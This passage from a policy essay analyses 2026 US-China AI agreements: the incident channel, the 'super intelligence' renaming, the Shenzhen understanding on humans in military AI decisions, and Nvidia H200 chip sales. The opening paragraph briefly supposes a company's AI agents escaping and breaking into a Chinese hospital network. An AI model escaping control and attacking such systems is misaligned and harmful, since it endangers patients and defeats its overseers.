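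How much secrecy the United States gives up through the channel depends on those details. Suppose an American company's agents escape and break into a Chinese hospital network. Telling Beijing quickly might prevent a retaliatory attack, but it could also reveal what the agents were able to do and how they got out. A government would give up some secrecy by promising to report such cases within a day, but very little if it could decide for itself what to report. The September agreement came closer to leaving that decision to each government.

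The United States also gave China some recognition. Berkowitz noted that the pact acknowledged China as a serious competitor, although Trump had said the main thing was to beat it. Giving recognition doesn't require the United States to give up chips or time, but a Chinese leader can use it at home.

Trump called the meeting "one of Friendship, Strength, and Success" for both countries, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a Manila Times story that described the visit as having more pomp than substance. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), opened with "Delivering for Americans" and listed the AI agreement alongside coal sales and tariff cuts, presenting it as one more item in a good trade deal.

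Analysts disagreed mainly about the value of a modest step. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but said that analysts valued the new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, one of the political scientists behind the ratification premium, was less hopeful. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which made it very difficult to act together. If she is right, the competitive language that makes talks politically safe for a leader at home also limits what the talks can achieve.

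### Artificial or super

The White House also announced that China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Trump disliked the word "artificial" because it made intelligence sound "fake", and thought the new term was "much more accurate" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)).

The White House and the Chinese State Council gave their new dialogue different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the White House calling it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The sentences containing these names were otherwise almost identical. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also used "artificial intelligence" in its announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

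Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that when reporters asked about the difference in terms, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China respected the American choice. The reply was polite and committed China to nothing. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his term, though Chinese readers saw no sign that Xi had accepted anything.

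On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term "super intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it. The United States had therefore founded a dialogue on super intelligence before defining the term. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Jiang Yuhao, a Chinese scholar, dismissed the renaming in the journal *Cultural Aspect*. He argued that heavy spending on AI had raised productivity mainly among software developers and data centre operators, and that a grander name would do nothing for other industries.

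The new name may also have made the agreement sound bigger than it was. Trump used "superintelligence" to mean AI of every kind, but researchers usually keep the word for systems far more capable than people, the kind that Sanders and Casar wanted to ban. A reader who knew the researchers' meaning could mistake the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which placed no controls on any AI, for an attempt to control such systems.

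### Shenzhen in November

Bessent lowered Americans' expectations for the next meeting. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

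Bessent's speech framed the talks more carefully than he had in May. Listeners could think the talks worthwhile without believing that China was behind or that it was trustworthy. The speech rested on much the same idea as Kennedy's 1963 argument that hostile countries keep the agreements that serve their own interests.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit for military AI, and counted it among the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three descriptions of it from the same interview:

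- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- The technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" without "a human being involved".

These are different promises. A ship's defences may fire automatically at an incoming missile because no sailor could react in time. The first promise would seem to forbid such automatic fire if AI made the decision, but the other two would allow it. The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of 500 targets is involved, although the machine has made nearly all the choices.

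The United States gave up little under the second and third versions. Pentagon policy already called for human judgement over the use of force, and no American commander was known to want AI to start a major operation alone. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding extends that idea to other major military actions, so it could matter more in future, when a general may be tempted to let faster machines decide. But it would be hard to verify, because the satellites that count missile silos cannot show whether a person or a program approved an attack.

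Bessent's wording also needs some caution because he was summarising the agreement in a television interview. Two months earlier, the White House had reported that China agreed to a name, which Beijing then declined to adopt. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

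Bessent said the military limit had "nothing to do with competition". He argued that American laboratories still had to keep their lead, because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Separating the limit from the race lets a hawk accept the limit without giving up the race. This argument works for a rule that slows nobody down, but a president could not use it for a six-month halt in training, which would plainly affect the competition.

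Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. This could partly reassure critics who feared the administration was being soft. But it was probably not meant to compensate for the Shenzhen agreement, because the administration was also under pressure for other reasons.

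Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). As of 5 December, the summit had not yet taken place and had added nothing to the AI agreements. Its publicity lists the American term "super intelligence" among the themes. The main unresolved issue between the two leaders appeared to be tariffs.

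### How Beijing described its own position

Xi also claimed strength in his remarks at the White House, saying that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. Only a leading power has that capability, so Xi presented China as a peer of the United States while sounding more cautious than Trump. Two days later, Vice President Han Zheng told the United Nations that countries should take a "people-centered approach" to AI.

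Unlike an American president, Xi had no election to lose and could count on the state press to print his version. He was probably speaking largely to other governments. China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. A promise of human control would reassure these partners without requiring any Chinese company to slow down.

China's foreign ministry called for the "open and inclusive development of AI" and accused those who wanted a slowdown of fear-mongering. China thus favoured human control of weapons but opposed a pause. These positions are consistent for a country that is behind, because human control would not stop it from catching up, while a general slowdown might if its terms preserved the gap.

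The two governments rejected the slowdown for opposite reasons. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, while Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's warnings as a trick to help the United States. They can't both be right about the same slowdown, though different terms could favour either country. Both governments told their people that caution was the rival's idea, which would make a real limit harder for either to defend later.

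Bessent said that China had entered the talks because America was ahead. Chinese state media and columnists, by contrast, thought Washington had asked for the talks because it was afraid of losing, Asia Times (2026) reported in July. A commentary in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, said that Chinese models were now going "toe-to-toe" with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that "the United States' panic makes sense". On this account, Washington no longer hoped to eliminate China as a competitor and wanted only to prolong its advantage.

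Talks between two countries don't show which of them is worried. A government might propose them because it is confident and wants to lock in rules that suit it, or because it is frightened and wants to gain time. Bessent also gave his critics evidence when he said in one speech that America was ahead and that the biggest risk of AI was China overtaking it. Americans could take this as a reason to keep up the effort, while Chinese readers could take it as a sign of fear.

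Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, made a more testable argument before the September summit. He predicted that it would produce a few "toothless" clauses on risk and that Washington would not move on export controls, because it wanted "maximum political gain at minimum cost". He also expected the policy of containing China to become more obvious after the November midterm elections. The first prediction held up well. The new chip restrictions of 16 November fit the second, though the Nvidia scandal might have led to them anyway.

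The American boasts did not keep Beijing away from the talks, and they probably did little harm because the agreements required so little of China. The boasts would matter more if Xi had to accept inspectors or a cap on computing power, because his critics could then quote Bessent to argue that he had given in to the stronger country.

### Selling chips to spread American technology

An American boast about chips seems to have done more damage. In July 2025, as the administration prepared to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the chip was not America's best, or even its third best, and that the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The *Financial Times* reported in August that Chinese leaders had found the remarks insulting, and that regulators had discouraged companies from buying the chip.

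The conflict between two audiences is unusually clear here, because the Chinese were also listening when Lutnick reassured Americans that the sale was a trap for China.

The argument for selling the chips is serious. Programmers who learn to use Nvidia's chips also learn its software, and switching to another maker's chips takes time and money. If Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they have less reason to buy from Huawei, its main Chinese rival, which would have less revenue to spend on catching up. Nvidia can invest its earnings from the sales in better chips. A ban has the opposite effect because it protects Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia's competition.

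But this framing set no limit on what the United States would sell. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The newest Nvidia chips remained off limits. Lutnick had reassured Americans in July that China was not getting even the third-best chip. Within five months, China could buy what Reuters calls the second best. The argument about spreading American technology could justify both decisions equally well. It could also justify selling the best chip, which is one reason voters can learn little from it.

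A chip gives a rival something that a dialogue does not. Its owner can use it for years to train models or run agents, and Washington cannot take it back if relations sour. The lead in computing power is also what would allow the United States to slow down safely, on Parrack's argument. Suppose, following Parrack's estimate, that China has 1 unit and the United States 9, and that American companies sell China another half unit. The ratio drops from 9 to

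9 / (1 + 0.5) = 6

If the chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers, the United States is left with 8.5 units and the ratio drops to about 5.7. Eisenhower designed his uranium pool so that equal contributions would widen the American lead, whereas a chip sale narrows that lead unless something offsets the extra supply.

The offset is supposed to come from Chinese chipmakers losing business. For the ratio to return to 9 in this example, they would have to produce half a unit less than they otherwise would, the same amount China bought. That could happen if they were about to meet the demand themselves, but it is much less likely if they are far behind, because they would have little production to displace. Bessent said in November that China was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind". If so, the sales give China computing power it could not soon have made,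 and the case for selling is weaker than it would be if China were a close competitor.

Lawder had written in May that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for it. The lack of orders suggests that Beijing takes the danger of dependence seriously, which is some evidence that the American argument was more than an excuse. It also suggests that the policy was failing to achieve its aim, since developers cannot become dependent on chips they don't buy. Offering the chips was still a concession by the United States, but so far a smaller one than the licences imply.

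### Whether the chip argument persuaded anyone

Despite Trump's reputation for toughness on China, the argument did not persuade many of the legislators who follow the country closely, including some in his own party. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned that the H200 could help China catch up. Democratic senators called the decision a danger to national security. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly for a bill, sponsored by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips as it can block sales of weapons.

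The administration itself was divided. After the allegations about Huang, Bessent said that the Treasury and Lutnick differed over chip restrictions, though by 20 November he was playing this down, as AsiaOne reported. Asia Times reported that Chinese companies had also imported Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies. Smuggling is separate from licensed sales, but reports of it are unlikely to make senators more comfortable with the licences.

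Describing the chip sales as "spreading American technology" may have done more to obscure them than to win support for them, because the phrase directs attention to Nvidia's market share and away from the computing power that China receives. The policy was public, unlike the secret Jupiter trade, but the administration kept the sales apart from the diplomacy. When CNBC asked Bessent in May about the newly cleared buyers, he said he did not know about the approvals and that they were a matter for the Commerce Department. In September Greer excluded chip controls from the talks. The official who announced the agreements therefore never had to explain why the United States was offering China chips without asking for a safety commitment in return.

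Applying the four questions to the talks and the sales separately shows how different they were.

| Step | What the United States gave up | Who could see it | What critics received | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol, May | Almost nothing | The public, in outline | A promise to spread American standards | Mild |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Possibly some secrecy, and recognition of China | The public, though the rules were undefined | Chip controls kept out of the talks | Mild |
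| Military AI, November | Little that it planned to do | The public, through Bessent's account | New chip limits, probably for other reasons | Mild, with doubts about how it would work |
| H200 sales | Access to valuable computing power | The public for the policy, few people for individual licences | A share of revenue and a ban on the newest chips | Strong, in both parties |

The talks belong with the cases in which a leader conceded little. Trump's reputation and Bessent's talk of leadership may have helped, but there was hardly any opposition. Biden's 2024 agreement with Xi on nuclear weapons caused no great quarrel either, even though Biden had no hawkish reputation to protect him. However, he was about to leave office, so critics had less to gain by attacking him. Congress also had no vote on any of the 2026 agreements, so sceptical senators could not demand something in return for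 ratification.

The chip sales come closer to a real concession, so they were harder to present as strength. Opposition was strong despite the talk of American technology, the revenue and the ban on the newest chips. It might have been stronger if Trump had openly offered the H200 as a gift to Xi, since some legislators care about Nvidia's market share. By the end of the year, the administration had shifted to defending the sales by pointing to what China could not have. In November Bessent stressed Trump's "very firm line" against anything better than the H200, and said that Washington had curtailed remote access to chips abroad.
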